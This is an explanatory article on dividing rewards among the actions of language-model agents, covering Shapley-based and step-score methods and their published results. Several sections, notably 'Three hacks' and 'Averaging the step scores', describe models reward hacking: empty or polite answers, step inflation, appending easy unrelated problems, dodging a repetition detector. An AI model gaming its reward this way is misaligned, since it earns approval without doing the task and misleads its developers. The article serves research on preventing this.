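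Blame based on lost performance also doesn't account for whether anyone broke a rule. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe a collision between two drivers. One ignored a stop sign but could not have avoided the crash by acting differently. The other was driving within the speed limit and would probably have avoided the crash by speeding. The law-abiding driver deserves more blame if only outcomes count. They see rule-based judgements as a complement to their approach. Human approval of a coding agent's actions has the same limitation if the reviewer scores only the result.

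### Average participation

As a compromise, Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a rule called *average participation*. It takes each possible group of agents, divides that group's loss equally among its *pivotal* members, and averages over all the groups. An agent is pivotal if it makes a difference to the loss of at least one group. With $m_S$ pivotal members in group $S$, a pivotal agent's blame is

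$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^n-1}\sum_{S \ni i} \frac{\Delta_S}{m_S}$$

and every other agent gets zero. The total blame equals the average loss over all non-empty groups, which can't exceed the full loss but may be much smaller. In return, an agent that improves the team's performance never gets more blame, as long as the same agents remain pivotal.

In the proof's example, the first agent's blame falls from 1 to 0.73 after it improves, as it should. But the guarantee doesn't cover this case, because the second agent stops being pivotal. If the combinations worth 0.9 were worth 0.4 instead, the first agent would still improve the result, but its blame would rise from 1 to 1.07.

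The guarantee depends on comparing agents with their best policies. Any group that includes agent $i$ would replace $i$'s current policy anyway, so that policy does not affect what the group could achieve. When the agent improves, every such group's loss falls by the same amount. Coalition values based on leaving actions out lack this property. In the original two-step example, average participation gives *b* 0.42 points and *a* nothing. Even if *a* were worth 0.01 alone, and therefore pivotal, it would get only 0.17.

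A developer could instead measure each action against the best alternative, but would need to know that alternative at every step. This is possible in a small simulation but rarely in a long coding task. Triantafyllou and colleagues also judge policies by their average results, whereas the approval given to a single run depends partly on luck. The axioms still conflict when applied to single actions, but the compromise is harder to apply.

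### A grid and a graph

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested performance monotonicity with two agents that steer one character across an 8×8 grid. The first agent picks the moves but sometimes underestimates the penalty for entering dangerous cells. The second can override a move for a small penalty, and it plans using a model of how often the first agent acts well. The team does best when that model is accurate, so the second agent should get the least blame then. This held under average participation and under a method that blames each agent for the improvement it could make alone. Under the Shapley value, the second agent could lower its blame by planning with an inaccurate model. The Banzhaf value gave the same result because it is identical to the Shapley value when there are two agents.

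In the second environment, four agents repeatedly choose between an upper and a lower path. The team gains a point at a step if enough agents take the lower path and loses a point otherwise, and all four start out on the upper path. The agents count for 1, 2, 3 and 4 units, and the team needs 1, 7, 9 or 10 units, so at least one, two, three or all four agents have to switch. A group can therefore recover either the whole loss or none of it, which gives these totals:

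| Minimum number who must switch | Shapley value | Improvement each could make alone | Banzhaf value | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 400% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 125% | 33% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 75% | 13% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 7% |

Only the Shapley value always accounts for the full loss. Average participation never assigns too much, but it accounts for little of the loss when success needs close coordination. Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every purpose. A long coding task resembles the bottom rows, since many of its actions are useless without the others.

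### When the evidence is uncertain

The calculations so far assume that the investigator knows every agent's policy. Triantafyllou and colleagues also consider policies estimated from data, with a known limit on the error. In their experiments, calculating Shapley blame from the single best estimate typically overstated an agent's blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty.

One remedy is to assume that the agents followed the best-performing team policy that fits the evidence. The total blame is then never too high, although one agent can still get more than it deserves. A stricter remedy is to give each agent the lowest blame it would get under any policy that fits. Triantafyllou and colleagues call this *Blackstone consistency*, after William Blackstone, who preferred letting ten guilty people escape to making one innocent person suffer. No agent then gets more blame than it would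 with full information, but the total shrinks as uncertainty grows. Average participation stayed closest to its full-information result, while the cautious Shapley method assigned more blame in total. Blame based on what each agent could improve alone fell to zero even with fairly small errors.

Too little blame is also a problem, because it weakens the incentive to improve. Negative shares calculated from a reward model's uncertain scores would have the same problem. If a developer always assumed the smallest plausible harm, the agent would lose the least reward for actions whose effects are hardest to judge, and training could push it towards those actions.

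## Computing Shapley shares, and results from training language models

A rule that averages marginal contributions needs a reward model to score every coalition it uses. $N$ actions have $2^N$ coalitions, counting the empty one, so three actions have 8, twenty have 1,048,576 and a hundred have about $10^{30}$. At a tenth of a second per score, scoring one run of twenty actions would take 29 hours. Training uses thousands of runs, so developers approximate the shares, and the approximations don't satisfy all the axioms.

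### Exact shares

If the coalition values can be anything, no algorithm can skip one. In the share of action $i$, the value $v(S)$ has the weight

$$\frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\ \text{ if } i \in S, \qquad -\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\ \text{ if } i \notin S$$

Neither weight is ever zero, so changing any one coalition's value changes every share. But the weights can be tiny. With twenty actions, the value of a ten-action coalition has a weight of about 1 in 1.8 million in each member's share. Estimates from a sample can still be good because single coalitions can matter so little.

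Shapley shares can be hard to compute even when $v$ has a simple formula. Suppose each action earns some points, and the reviewer approves the run only if the total reaches a pass mark. An action's share is then the fraction of orders in which adding it brings the total up to the pass mark. Xiaotie Deng and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 1994 that this calculation is #P-complete. A fast method for it would also give a fast way to count the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, and computer scientists widely believe that no such method exists.

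Some kinds of game are easy:

- If only single actions and pairs matter, twenty actions have at most 210 Harsanyi dividends. Each pair's dividend splits in half, and no averaging over orders is necessary.
- If the approval is the sum of scores for two separate subtasks with ten actions each, linearity allows a separate division of each score. That takes 2,048 coalition values instead of a million.
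- If a run consists of ten interchangeable searches and ten interchangeable edits, only the number of each matters, which leaves 121 different values.
- In the pass-mark game, if the points are small whole numbers, a table that counts groups of actions by size and total gives the shares quickly.

A reward model is a neural network, and nobody can count on it having any of these structures.

### Sampling random orders

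The simplest way to estimate the shares is to draw a random order, add the actions one at a time and record what each one contributes, then repeat this for $m$ orders and average the results. If the sample for the coding example contained only the orders A, B, C and B, C, A, the estimated shares would be 2 for the log, 5 for the edit and 3 for the report, instead of 1.67, 5.67 and 2.67.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded random numbers, limits the error. If every marginal contribution lies between 0 and 1, the estimate $\hat\phi_i$ satisfies

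$$P\bigl(|\hat\phi_i-\phi_i|\ge\varepsilon\bigr)\le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

orders are enough to keep the error below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. An error of 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 740 orders. Each order needs one new score per action, so a run of twenty actions takes roughly 15,000 evaluations. The same orders serve for all twenty shares, but the 95% applies to each share separately. Getting all twenty right at once with that confidence takes about 1,340 orders. If contributions can range from −1 to 1, every figure is four times as large.

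When twenty actions divide an approval of 1, the average share is 0.05, so the permitted error is as large as the average share. Cutting the error to a tenth of that share would take 100 times as many orders, or about 1.5 million evaluations, which is more than the exact calculation needs. But Hoeffding's inequality assumes the worst case. If an action's contributions have a standard deviation of only 0.1, 740 orders give a typical error below 0.004.

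Training can also use noisier estimates than an explanation for a person can. The estimates are right on average, and a policy-gradient update is proportional to its weights, so even one random order per run gives the same average update as the exact shares. This takes only twenty evaluations per run, although the agent may need more runs because of the extra noise. The estimates are no longer right on average if a later step clips them or divides them by an estimated total.

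Other methods sample coalitions instead of orders, as Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) do in *SAVOIR*, a method for training dialogue agents.

### Grouping actions with the Owen value

Another way to reduce computation is to group related actions. In 1977, the mathematician Guillermo Owen proposed a version of the Shapley value for games with grouped players. It averages only over the orders in which the members of each group arrive consecutively.

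Suppose the log and the edit form a group and the report stands alone. Four of the six orders remain, and the shares become 1.5 for the log, 5.5 for the edit and 3 for the report. These differ from the Shapley shares only because of the 2 points that need all three actions. The Shapley value splits those points into thirds, while the Owen value gives 1 point to the report and half a point each to the log and the edit.

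Grouping actions reduces the number of coalition values needed, and the reduction is larger for longer runs. In each coalition the rule uses, at most one group is partly present, and every other group is either wholly present or wholly absent. Sixteen actions in four groups of four therefore need 464 coalition values instead of 65,536. Dividing the groups into subgroups reduces the number further.

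The Owen value also removes the incentive to cut an action into pieces, provided that the person or program choosing the groups puts the pieces in the same one. If two half-edits form a group, together they get the same 5.67 points that the whole edit would have received.

### SCAR

Cao and colleagues use Owen values in SCAR to divide a reward model's score among parts of a single response. These parts are the players: tokens in very short responses, phrases identified by a grammatical parser in medium-length ones, and sentences in long ones. The method replaces absent parts with blanks, scores the result, and gives each part its share as reward at its last token. Arranging neighbouring parts in nested groups reduces the number of scores needed from exponential in the number of parts to roughly the square of that number.

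They trained three models with PPO, with five random seeds for each method. GPT-2 small continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier rewarded it for positive ones. A 1-billion-parameter model summarised Reddit posts, with a reward model that agreed with about 74% of held-out human preferences. A 7-billion-parameter model answered users' requests, with a reward model trained on human ratings of helpfulness. The average rewards on test prompts were:

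| Task | Reward at the end only | Equal split | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Dialogue | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

These scores come from the same reward models used in training, so they show that SCAR is better at raising the score. Cao and colleagues also used other language models to compare about a thousand responses per task. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred SCAR's summaries to those from end-only rewards 61.2% of the time, and to those from attention-based credit 60.3% of the time. In dialogue, GPT-4 Turbo preferred SCAR's responses 56.3% of the time over end-only rewards and 54.9% of the time over attention-based credit.

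The reward model's scores and the judge's win rates agree well for dialogue but not for summaries. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 0.38-point gain in dialogue corresponds to winning about 59% of comparisons, close to the judge's 56.3%. The 2.75-point gain for summaries corresponds to about 94%, but SCAR won only 61.2%. Average scores do not convert exactly into win rates, and the judge may be inaccurate. Still, a gap this large suggests that much of the higher score for summaries did not reflect better summaries.

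The choice of units greatly affected training time. On summaries, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours with tokens as players and 7 with phrases, and the rewards rose about equally fast per step. For the same GPU time, phrase-level SCAR earned more reward than the other methods, while the token-level version earned less than attention-based credit. Cao and colleagues had enough compute for only one run of the token-level version, so small differences between the curves mean little, but a sevenfold difference in GPU time is unlikely to be due to chance.

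None of these responses was longer than 256 tokens. A software-repair run might have 100 turns and 200,000 tokens. If the number of scores grows as the square of the number of turns, this run would need about 10,000 scores, and the reward model would have to read around a billion tokens to divide a single approval.

### OSPO

OSPO, the method of Nath and colleagues, reduces the computation further by scoring only groups of adjacent players. Their main task is product search. A model rewrites a shopper's query and a retrieval system runs it. The reward is the NDCG of the results, a number from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant products appear nearer the top. The players are phrases of the rewritten query, such as "blue midi dress" and "summer wedding". Search suits this approach because shoppers often type fragments, so a retrieval system can score part of a query sensibly.

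A coalition must be an unbroken stretch of phrases, usually at most eight. A phrase's share is the plain average of its marginal contributions to the stretches that it can join without leaving a gap:

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{|C_j|}\sum_{S \in C_j}\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $C_j$ contains the empty coalition and every unbroken run of phrases directly before or after phrase $j$. Twenty phrases have at most 211 such coalitions, compared with about a million without the restriction. The fashion queries had about eight phrases and needed about 40 searches each, at 4 milliseconds per search. Nath and colleagues put the extra work at 5.8% of the time spent generating responses, but their full training runs took about 1.6 times as long as GRPO's. Something else in the method must take time, because a constant percentage doesn't accumulate over many steps, as they suggest the 5.8% does.

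They tested it on real Amazon queries and on fashion queries that a language model wrote from the purchase histories of H&M customers. The NDCG on test queries was:

| Model size and data | GRPO | PPO | OSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, Amazon | 0.418 | – | 0.522 |
| 7 billion, H&M | 0.379 | – | 0.436 |
| 3 billion, H&M | 0.385 | 0.403 | 0.422 |
| 1.5 billion, H&M | 0.307 | 0.333 | 0.361 |

OSPO did better than GRPO in every row, and better than PPO without PPO's second network. Nath and colleagues also checked whether the shares identify useful phrases. The shares had a correlation of 0.289 with how well each phrase retrieved the product on its own, compared with 0.078 for attention weights. This comparison favours OSPO, because a phrase's result on its own is one of the numbers averaged to compute its share.

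In a second task, the model summarised a customer's tastes and a reward model scored the summary, with its sentences treated as the players. The scores of fragments fluctuated. In one example, the first five sentences scored 4.78, adding the sixth lowered the score to −2.99, and the first ten scored 3.91. A language-model judge still preferred OSPO's summaries to GRPO's, by 49.1% to 42.5%.

Nath and colleagues conclude that the restriction to neighbours is essential. In tests during training on Amazon queries, the best setting reached an NDCG of 0.782 with the restriction, and the score fell to 0.113 without it. But the first run sampled up to 96 coalitions and the second only 16. Measuring a phrase's marginal contribution requires the scores of two coalitions that differ only by that phrase. Eight phrases form 256 coalitions, and a random sample of 16 contains on average only about 0.5 such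 pairs per phrase. The score may therefore have fallen only because 16 scattered coalitions are too few.

The restriction has a more serious drawback for agents. Suppose a run earns approval only because the agent read a file at turn 3 and used it at turn 30. No stretch of eight turns contains both, so every coalition the method compares has zero value and neither turn gets any credit. Nath and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates may underrepresent such long-range dependencies.

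### Shares that no longer add up

In the coding example, the log can join the empty coalition, the edit, or the edit and the report together. It contributes 0, 2 and 4 respectively, an average of 2. The edit can join the empty coalition, the log or the report, and contributes 4, 6 and 4, an average of 4.67. It can't join the log and the report together, because they aren't neighbours until the edit is present. The report contributes 2, 2 and 4, an average of 2.67. The three shares add up to 9.33 instead of 10.

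Nath and colleagues call these shares Owen values and assume in a proof that they add up to the reward. Unlike true Owen values, these shares do not, because each is an average that gives every available stretch the same weight.

A rule by the economist Roger Myerson would make the shares add up to the total again without any further scores. It values a coalition with gaps by adding the values of its unbroken stretches, then takes the ordinary Shapley value. In the example, the log and the report without the edit are worth 0 + 2 = 2, the same score the reviewer gave them, so the shares are again 1.67, 5.67 and 2.67.

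OSPO rescales instead. It first calculates the weight $\hat A$ that GRPO would give every token of the response. It then multiplies this by each token's fraction of the total share and by the number of tokens $T$:

$$w_t = T\cdot\frac{\phi_t}{\sum_k \phi_k}\cdot\hat A$$

The average weight is then $\hat A$ whatever the length of the response, which was the purpose of the rescaling. For three actions of equal length, the weights are:

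| | A (log) | B (edit) | C (report) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of the total share | 0.21 | 0.5 | 0.29 | |
| Weight if the run is above average ($\hat A = 1$) | 0.64 | 1.5 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Weight if the run is below average ($\hat A = -1$) | −0.64 | −1.5 | −0.86 | −1 |

In the last row, the edit gets the largest penalty because it contributed the most. An action with a share of zero gets no penalty, and an action with a negative share gets a positive weight, so training encourages an action that did harm.

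These errors may not cancel between good and bad runs. Suppose the agent makes two attempts. The first is the example run, which earns 10 points. In the second, the agent makes the same edit without reading the log, adds two useless actions, and earns 4 points. GRPO gives the attempts weights of +1 and −1. OSPO then gives the edit +1.5 in the first attempt, where it earned half of the total share, and −3 in the second, where it earned all of it. On balance, OSPO discourages the edit, even though it earned at least half of the points in each attempt, while the useless actions get no penalty. Uniform weighting would give the edit +1 and −1.

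The paper doesn't address this. It states that a token with a larger share always gets a larger weight, which is true only when $\hat A$ is positive. One variant replaces the shares with their ranks, which avoids negative fractions but still punishes the most useful part of a poor response the most. Another limits the size of the weights without changing their direction. The published procedure also doesn't handle responses whose shares add up to zero, which makes the division impossible. That can easily happen when a query retrieves nothing useful. OSPO still did well in its own experiments, so the problem didn't stop it from working on short search queries.

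Adding to $\hat A$ would be safer than multiplying it. A developer could add an action's share minus the average share, in suitable units. With the fractions above, the below-average run would get −1.36 for the log, −0.5 for the edit and −1.14 for the report. These still average −1, and the edit gets the mildest penalty. Nath and colleagues do not test this version.

### Dialogue and teams of agents

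In *SAVOIR*, Feng and colleagues divide credit among one speaker's lines in a negotiation or similar dialogue. For each sampled coalition, they keep only some of the lines, with the partner's replies, then have two models finish the conversation twice and average the scores. A weighted regression estimates the Shapley values from these averages. In their worked example, four lines get 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.3, which add up to the gain of 3 points. They then rescale the shares so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 10, which gives 0.83, 4.17, 10 and 0. The last line now gets nothing even though it helped, and the best line of a terrible dialogue would also get 10. On 14 hard scenarios, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on these rescaled shares scored 7.18 out of 10 for reaching its goals, compared with 6.68 when a language model had assigned the credit directly. Another version, which gave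 every coalition the score of the finished dialogue, scored 6.96. By that description all its shares would be equal, so better division may explain less than half of the gain from 6.68 to 7.18.

SHARP, the method for teams in *Who Deserves the Reward?*, has "Shapley" in its name but only removes one worker at a time from the finished run. The agent that plans the work gets a bonus based on its workers' average positive credit. SHARP adds these credits to the team's reward instead of multiplying, so it avoids OSPO's problem with poor runs. On four question-answering benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 32.56, compared with 30.81 for the best earlier multi-agent method. Computing all the credits nearly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds. It also raised accuracy on one benchmark from 47.00% to 50.76%, but that test has only 200 questions, so the gain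 is seven or eight answers.

### Which axioms survive

| Rule | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over random orders | yes | only on average | yes | yes, if the orders are the same |
| Owen value (SCAR) | yes | only within a group or between whole groups | yes | yes, if the groups are the same |
| Neighbour-only average (OSPO) | no | no | yes | yes |
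| OSPO after rescaling | no | no | yes | no |
| SAVOIR after rescaling | no | yes | no | no |
| Removing one worker (SHARP) | no | yes | yes | yes |

Shares estimated from random orders satisfy efficiency exactly, however few orders the developer draws, because the contributions in each order add up to the run's approval. A null player also gets exactly zero. Two interchangeable actions can get different estimates by chance, but the difference shrinks as the sample grows.

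Taking more samples doesn't reduce OSPO's violation of symmetry. Suppose any two of three actions earn 1 point. The actions are interchangeable, but the neighbour-only average gives the middle one 0.67 and the others 0.33 each, because the middle action can join a neighbour on either side. An agent could earn larger shares by placing an action in the middle of its work.

Rescaling undermines the fairness axioms most. The neighbour-only average still satisfies contribution monotonicity, because it gives every marginal contribution a fixed positive weight. But after OSPO divides by the total, an action's weight in a good run can fall just because another action contributed more. SAVOIR's rescaling also violates the null player axiom. If three lines have shares of −1, 0 and 1, the line that made no difference gets 5 out of 10.

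All four papers justify their credit assignments by appealing to the Shapley value's fairness properties or to marginal contribution. Only SCAR trains on shares that satisfy efficiency, which supports the result that the best policies stay unchanged. Support for the other three methods has to come from their experiments.

### Evidence on reward hacking

For the film reviews, Cao and colleagues plotted reward against the trained model's distance from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. At the same distance, training with SCAR earned more reward than training with end-only rewards. They take this as a sign that the improvement is genuine, since a model that exploits its reward often drifts towards strange text.

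The curve is evidence against one kind of hacking, in which a model gains reward only by moving far from normal language. But both the reward and the distance are computed using models, and neither measures whether the reviews are good. If the classifier overrates some ordinary phrase, a method that finds the phrase quickly will earn more reward at a small distance. The curve could therefore result from either learning or hacking more efficiently.

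Nath and colleagues found that GRPO reached a higher training reward than OSPO on the H&M queries, 0.760 against 0.698. But on 500 test queries, GRPO's score collapsed somewhere between steps 400 and 750, while OSPO's rose to about 0.45. They call this reward hacking in the form of overfitting.

Overfitting is the better word because the training and test scores both measure how well the query retrieves the right product. The gap between them shows that what the model learned with GRPO did not carry over to new queries, but it doesn't show that the model found a way to score well without helping the shopper. Nath and colleagues also point out that GRPO's reasoning became shorter as its test score fell, while OSPO's stayed long. But OSPO calculates shares only for the final query. As the formula is written, the reasoning before the query gets a share of zero and so no weight, which may be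 enough to explain why its length did not change.

Changing the retrieval system comes closer to testing for hacking, because a model that had learned the quirks of one system should do worse with another. On Amazon queries, OSPO still led GRPO, 0.394 to 0.301. A second table in the paper gives 0.369 and 0.226 for what seems to be the same test, so the size of the lead is uncertain. On H&M queries, the lead almost vanished, at 0.190 to 0.184, and an untrained model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.216. Most of what the two 7-billion-parameter models had learned on H&M depended on the original system.

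In a separate test on film reviews, GRPO's outputs shrank to almost nothing within 300 steps, apparently because an empty review contains nothing negative. OSPO avoided this and earned more reward. This is evidence that OSPO is stable, but the test again measured success only by reward.

None of these experiments compares human approval with true quality over a long period of training. A developer could do so by training one agent on Shapley shares and another on uniform weights, both against the same imperfect reward model, and continuing well past the point where the scores stop improving quickly. At regular intervals, people with enough time to check each agent's work thoroughly would rate it. If an agent's reward kept rising while these ratings fell, it would be hacking the reward, and the comparison would show which way of dividing approval led to hacking sooner. *SAVOIR* is the only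 one of the four papers with human judges. Five experts rated how strategic the responses were and preferred its division of credit to a language model's in 67% of comparisons, but they did not rate the model repeatedly as training continued.

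## Other rules: the worst step, the average step and approval of each action

All the rules so far start with one score for the whole run. A *process reward model* instead scores each step, and training combines the scores. There is no fixed total for the efficiency axiom to preserve, so the combined score can change with the number of steps even if the work stays the same.

Suppose a process reward model gives the coding agent 6 out of 10 for reading the log, 9 for the edit and 7 for the report. The table shows three ways of combining such scores. In the third row, the agent skips reading the log, and the model doesn't lower the edit's score even though the edit is now incomplete.

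| Run | Step scores | Sum | Average | Worst | Reviewer's approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log, edit, report | 6, 9, 7 | 22 | 7.3 | 6 | 10 |
| The same, with the edit in three parts | 6, 9, 9, 9, 7 | 40 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Edit and report only | 9, 7 | 16 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| A polite closing remark only | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Splitting the edit nearly doubles the sum of the scores and also raises their average. It doesn't change the worst score, but dropping the lowest-scoring step raises it, even if the run needed that step. Models have learned to do both during training.

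### Counting only the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that adding up step scores is the main reason process reward models lead to reward hacking. Developers who use these models to choose among finished answers usually rank each answer by its lowest-scoring step. The training method PURE uses the same quantity. It replaces each step score $r_i$ with

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

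The fraction is a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Lower-scoring steps get larger weights, and a smaller setting $T$ gives more of the weight to the worst step. Training then adds up the new scores from each step onwards, as usual, to get that step's *return*.

Suppose that scores can be negative and that the edit was a mistake. With $T = 0.1$, the value used in the main experiments, the edit gets over 99.9% of the weight:

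| | A (log) | B (edit) | C (report) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step score | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Return with summed scores | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Return with PURE | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

With summed scores, the bad edit has a positive return because a good report follows it. PURE gives the worst score to the worst step and every step before it, since those earlier steps led to it, and gives later steps almost nothing. The total is a weighted average of the step scores, so it can't exceed the highest step score, however many steps the run has.

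Cheng and colleagues trained three models on about 8,000 mathematics problems, using a process reward model that had learned from human judgements of single steps. When they summed the step scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. This happened even when a tenth of the problems also had known answers to check against. With PURE, training was stable for more than 200 steps. The average accuracies were:

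| Starting model | Before training | Known answers only | Step scores only | Step scores, plus answers for 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The paper gives an average of 49.3 for the middle model with step scores only, but the five results average 48.3. The mixture did best for all three models. Its largest lead depends on one competition test, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% and the other two versions scored 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, the three versions of the model with that lead average within a point of each other. Training with step scores matched the accuracy of training on known answers in about 30% as many training steps.

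A strict minimum may not be necessary. In a shorter test, $T = 0.1$ gave 45.6%, while a stricter minimum ($T = 0.01$) and a much more even weighting ($T = 1$) both gave 42.8%. All three settings keep the total within the range of the step scores, so this limit may explain more of the stability than the focus on the worst step.

### Three hacks

Cheng and colleagues describe three ways models exploited the step scores. The first, which PURE avoided, was to think without solving. Planning steps scored higher than attempts at a solution, so summing the scores made planning more likely and faulty solution steps less likely. One model, asked to evaluate a trigonometric expression, wrote seven steps about which identities might help and never substituted any numbers.

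The second was to write everything as one step. An early version of the method subtracted the other attempts' average score per step, so a response with more steps lost more. The model stopped writing the blank lines that separated steps. Calculating the average per token removed the bias.

The third was to write almost nothing. In every experiment that trained models on step scores alone, the models eventually answered problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or an empty response. The process reward model scores each step from the text before it, so the score can't reflect that no solution will follow, and a polite remark contains no mistakes. For PURE this began around training step 270, when step scores kept rising while correctness fell sharply.

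This collapse came later under the worst-step rule than under summing, but the rule also encourages the hack, because deleting a step can never lower the minimum of the remaining scores. Training stayed stable when a tenth of the problems had known answers, because "Thank you." never matches an answer.

Training could still fail when the answers were known. In a run with doubled step scores, the model began to write long, repetitive responses that still ended in the right answer, and training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues tried detecting such responses and giving them no reward, but the model learned to repeat itself with near-synonyms, which the detector missed.

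### What the worst-step rule ignores

PURE breaks efficiency, because its total is roughly the worst step's score, whatever a reviewer thinks of the whole run. It also breaks the other three axioms:

- *Symmetry*: if a run succeeds only when every step is present, the steps are interchangeable, but the worst one gets nearly everything.
- *Null player*: if a needless step scores 0.2 and all the others score 0.9, the needless step gets nearly the whole total.
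- *Linearity*: if one reviewer scores two steps 1 and 5 and another scores them 5 and 1, the two minimums add up to 2, but the minimum of the combined scores is 6.

Improving a step can even lower its return. Suppose an edit scores 0.5 and the report after it scores 0.2. With $T = 0.1$, the report's return is 0.19. If the agent raises the report's score to 0.9, the edit becomes the worst step and the report's return falls to 0.02.

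For agents, the more serious problem is that the rule gives almost no credit for recovery. If a coding agent breaks a file at turn 10 and repairs it at turn 12, the reviewer may give full approval, but the worst score is still the one for turn 10. The repair gets about as much credit as a useless action. This may do little harm in mathematics, the only domain Cheng and colleagues tested, because one wrong step often spoils the answer. But long agent runs normally contain mistakes and repairs.

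### Averaging the step scores

A plain average also limits the total, but Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, found that models could exploit it too. Their process reward model judges each step of a solution and then gives a verdict on the whole. They used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO. One of their reward formulas was

$$R = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

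where $k$ of the solution's $n$ steps are correct and $y$ is 1 if the verdict is favourable and 0 otherwise. Suppose a failed solution has ten steps, four of them wrong. The reward is 0.24, and adding ten trivial steps raises it to 0.32.

Rahman and colleagues call this *step inflation*. In one example, the model solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later, reaching the same answer both times. The later solution spent nine steps on a conversion that took two in the earlier one. GRPO amplifies even tiny gains. If every attempt at a problem succeeds, the attempts' rewards differ only in the fraction of correct steps, and dividing by the standard deviation turns that small difference into a full-sized training signal.

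Another formula had the opposite effect. Each correct step earned $1/K$ in a solution of $K$ steps, and each wrong one lost $1/K$. A fully correct solution therefore earned 1 in total, however many steps it had. But the algorithm then subtracted the average score of all steps in all attempts from each step. Suppose there are two attempts, both entirely correct:

| | Solution in ten steps | Solution in one step |
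|---|---|---|
| Score per step | 0.1 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |
| Total after subtracting the average (0.18) from each step | −0.82 | +0.82 |

The models learned to put the whole solution into a single step. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the undiluted reward of 1/1, but judging from the formula, the subtraction seems to have been responsible, since the totals were equal before it. PURE's one-step hack had the same cause.

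A third approach, *selective advantage*, starts from the uniform GRPO weight and sets it to zero for steps judged wrong in above-average runs and steps judged correct in below-average runs. This also made solutions grow longer during training. The reward model missed more errors in longer solutions, and under this rule a failed solution gets no penalty if the model finds no wrong step in it.

Rahman and colleagues mention penalties on the number of steps as a remedy for selective advantage and for the single-step hack, but do not say how they calculated them. They also had to restrict each response to one answer with nothing after it. Without this rule, a model that failed at the given problem learned to add an easy, unrelated problem and solve it. The reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on competition problems fell to nearly zero.

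On three benchmarks, selective advantage averaged 44.0%, the $1/K$ rule 41.2% and the verdict alone 41.1%. In separate results, however, the verdict-only model averages 45.1% on the same three benchmarks, so it is unclear whether selective advantage was better. The paper's main result uses the verdict alone, which gives every step in a run the same weight. That method reached 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on known answers.

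Judging the steps still helped, since a reward model that gave a verdict without doing so produced an accuracy of only 33.5% on the three benchmarks. In these experiments, checking each step was useful mainly for getting the total right, and turning step judgements into separate rewards mostly gave the model something to exploit.

### Shares set by bargaining

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, return to dividing a fixed total. They treat the sentences of a response as parties bargaining over its reward, and borrow a solution by the mathematician John Nash. It rests on symmetry and three other axioms:

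- *Pareto efficiency*: nobody could get more without somebody else getting less.
- *Scale invariance*: measuring one party's gains in different units does not change the agreement.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: removing options that the parties would not have chosen does not change the agreement.

Neither the null player axiom nor linearity is on the list.

The method deletes single words from a sentence and records how the reward model's score and the sentence's *embedding* (a list of numbers representing its meaning) change. From up to three such deletions, it estimates an influence vector $v_i$ for each sentence. It then looks for positive numbers $\beta_i$ that satisfy

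$$u_i = v_i \cdot \sum_j \beta_j v_j, \qquad u_i\,\beta_i = 1$$

and gives each sentence the fraction $u_i / \sum_j u_j$ of the reward. A small network divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

The sentences' shares add up to the reward, but as with attention-based credit, no share can have the opposite sign to the reward. With two sentences, the shares are proportional to the lengths of the influence vectors, whatever their directions, unless the vectors point in exactly opposite directions. Suppose a response earns 6 points, with a helpful sentence adding 9 and an insult subtracting 3. The Shapley shares are 9 and −3. If the lengths of the influence vectors are in the ratio three to one, bargaining gives the helpful sentence 4.5 and the insult 1.5. Training with the bargaining shares then encourages the insult if the response is better than average.

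In a below-average response, the sentence with the largest share gets the largest penalty, as it did in OSPO. Chen and colleagues limit this effect by mixing the weights with a uniform weight and capping them. Their last step also breaks scale invariance, because doubling the length of one sentence's influence vector raises that sentence's share. They say they chose bargaining because it gives a smooth allocation under a fixed budget, and that other mechanisms with similar properties could replace it.

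GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, rated responses from a 2-billion-parameter model trained this way better than those from standard training in 58.1% of comparisons and worse in 28.4%, with the rest tied. Against SCAR, the figures were 45.6% and 35.3%. A 4-billion-parameter model did about equally well. In a separate comparison with a reward model as judge, the method beat standard training on all five datasets but lost to attention-based credit on two and to SCAR on one. It took 81.5% more time per step than standard training, while SCAR took 131.2% more.

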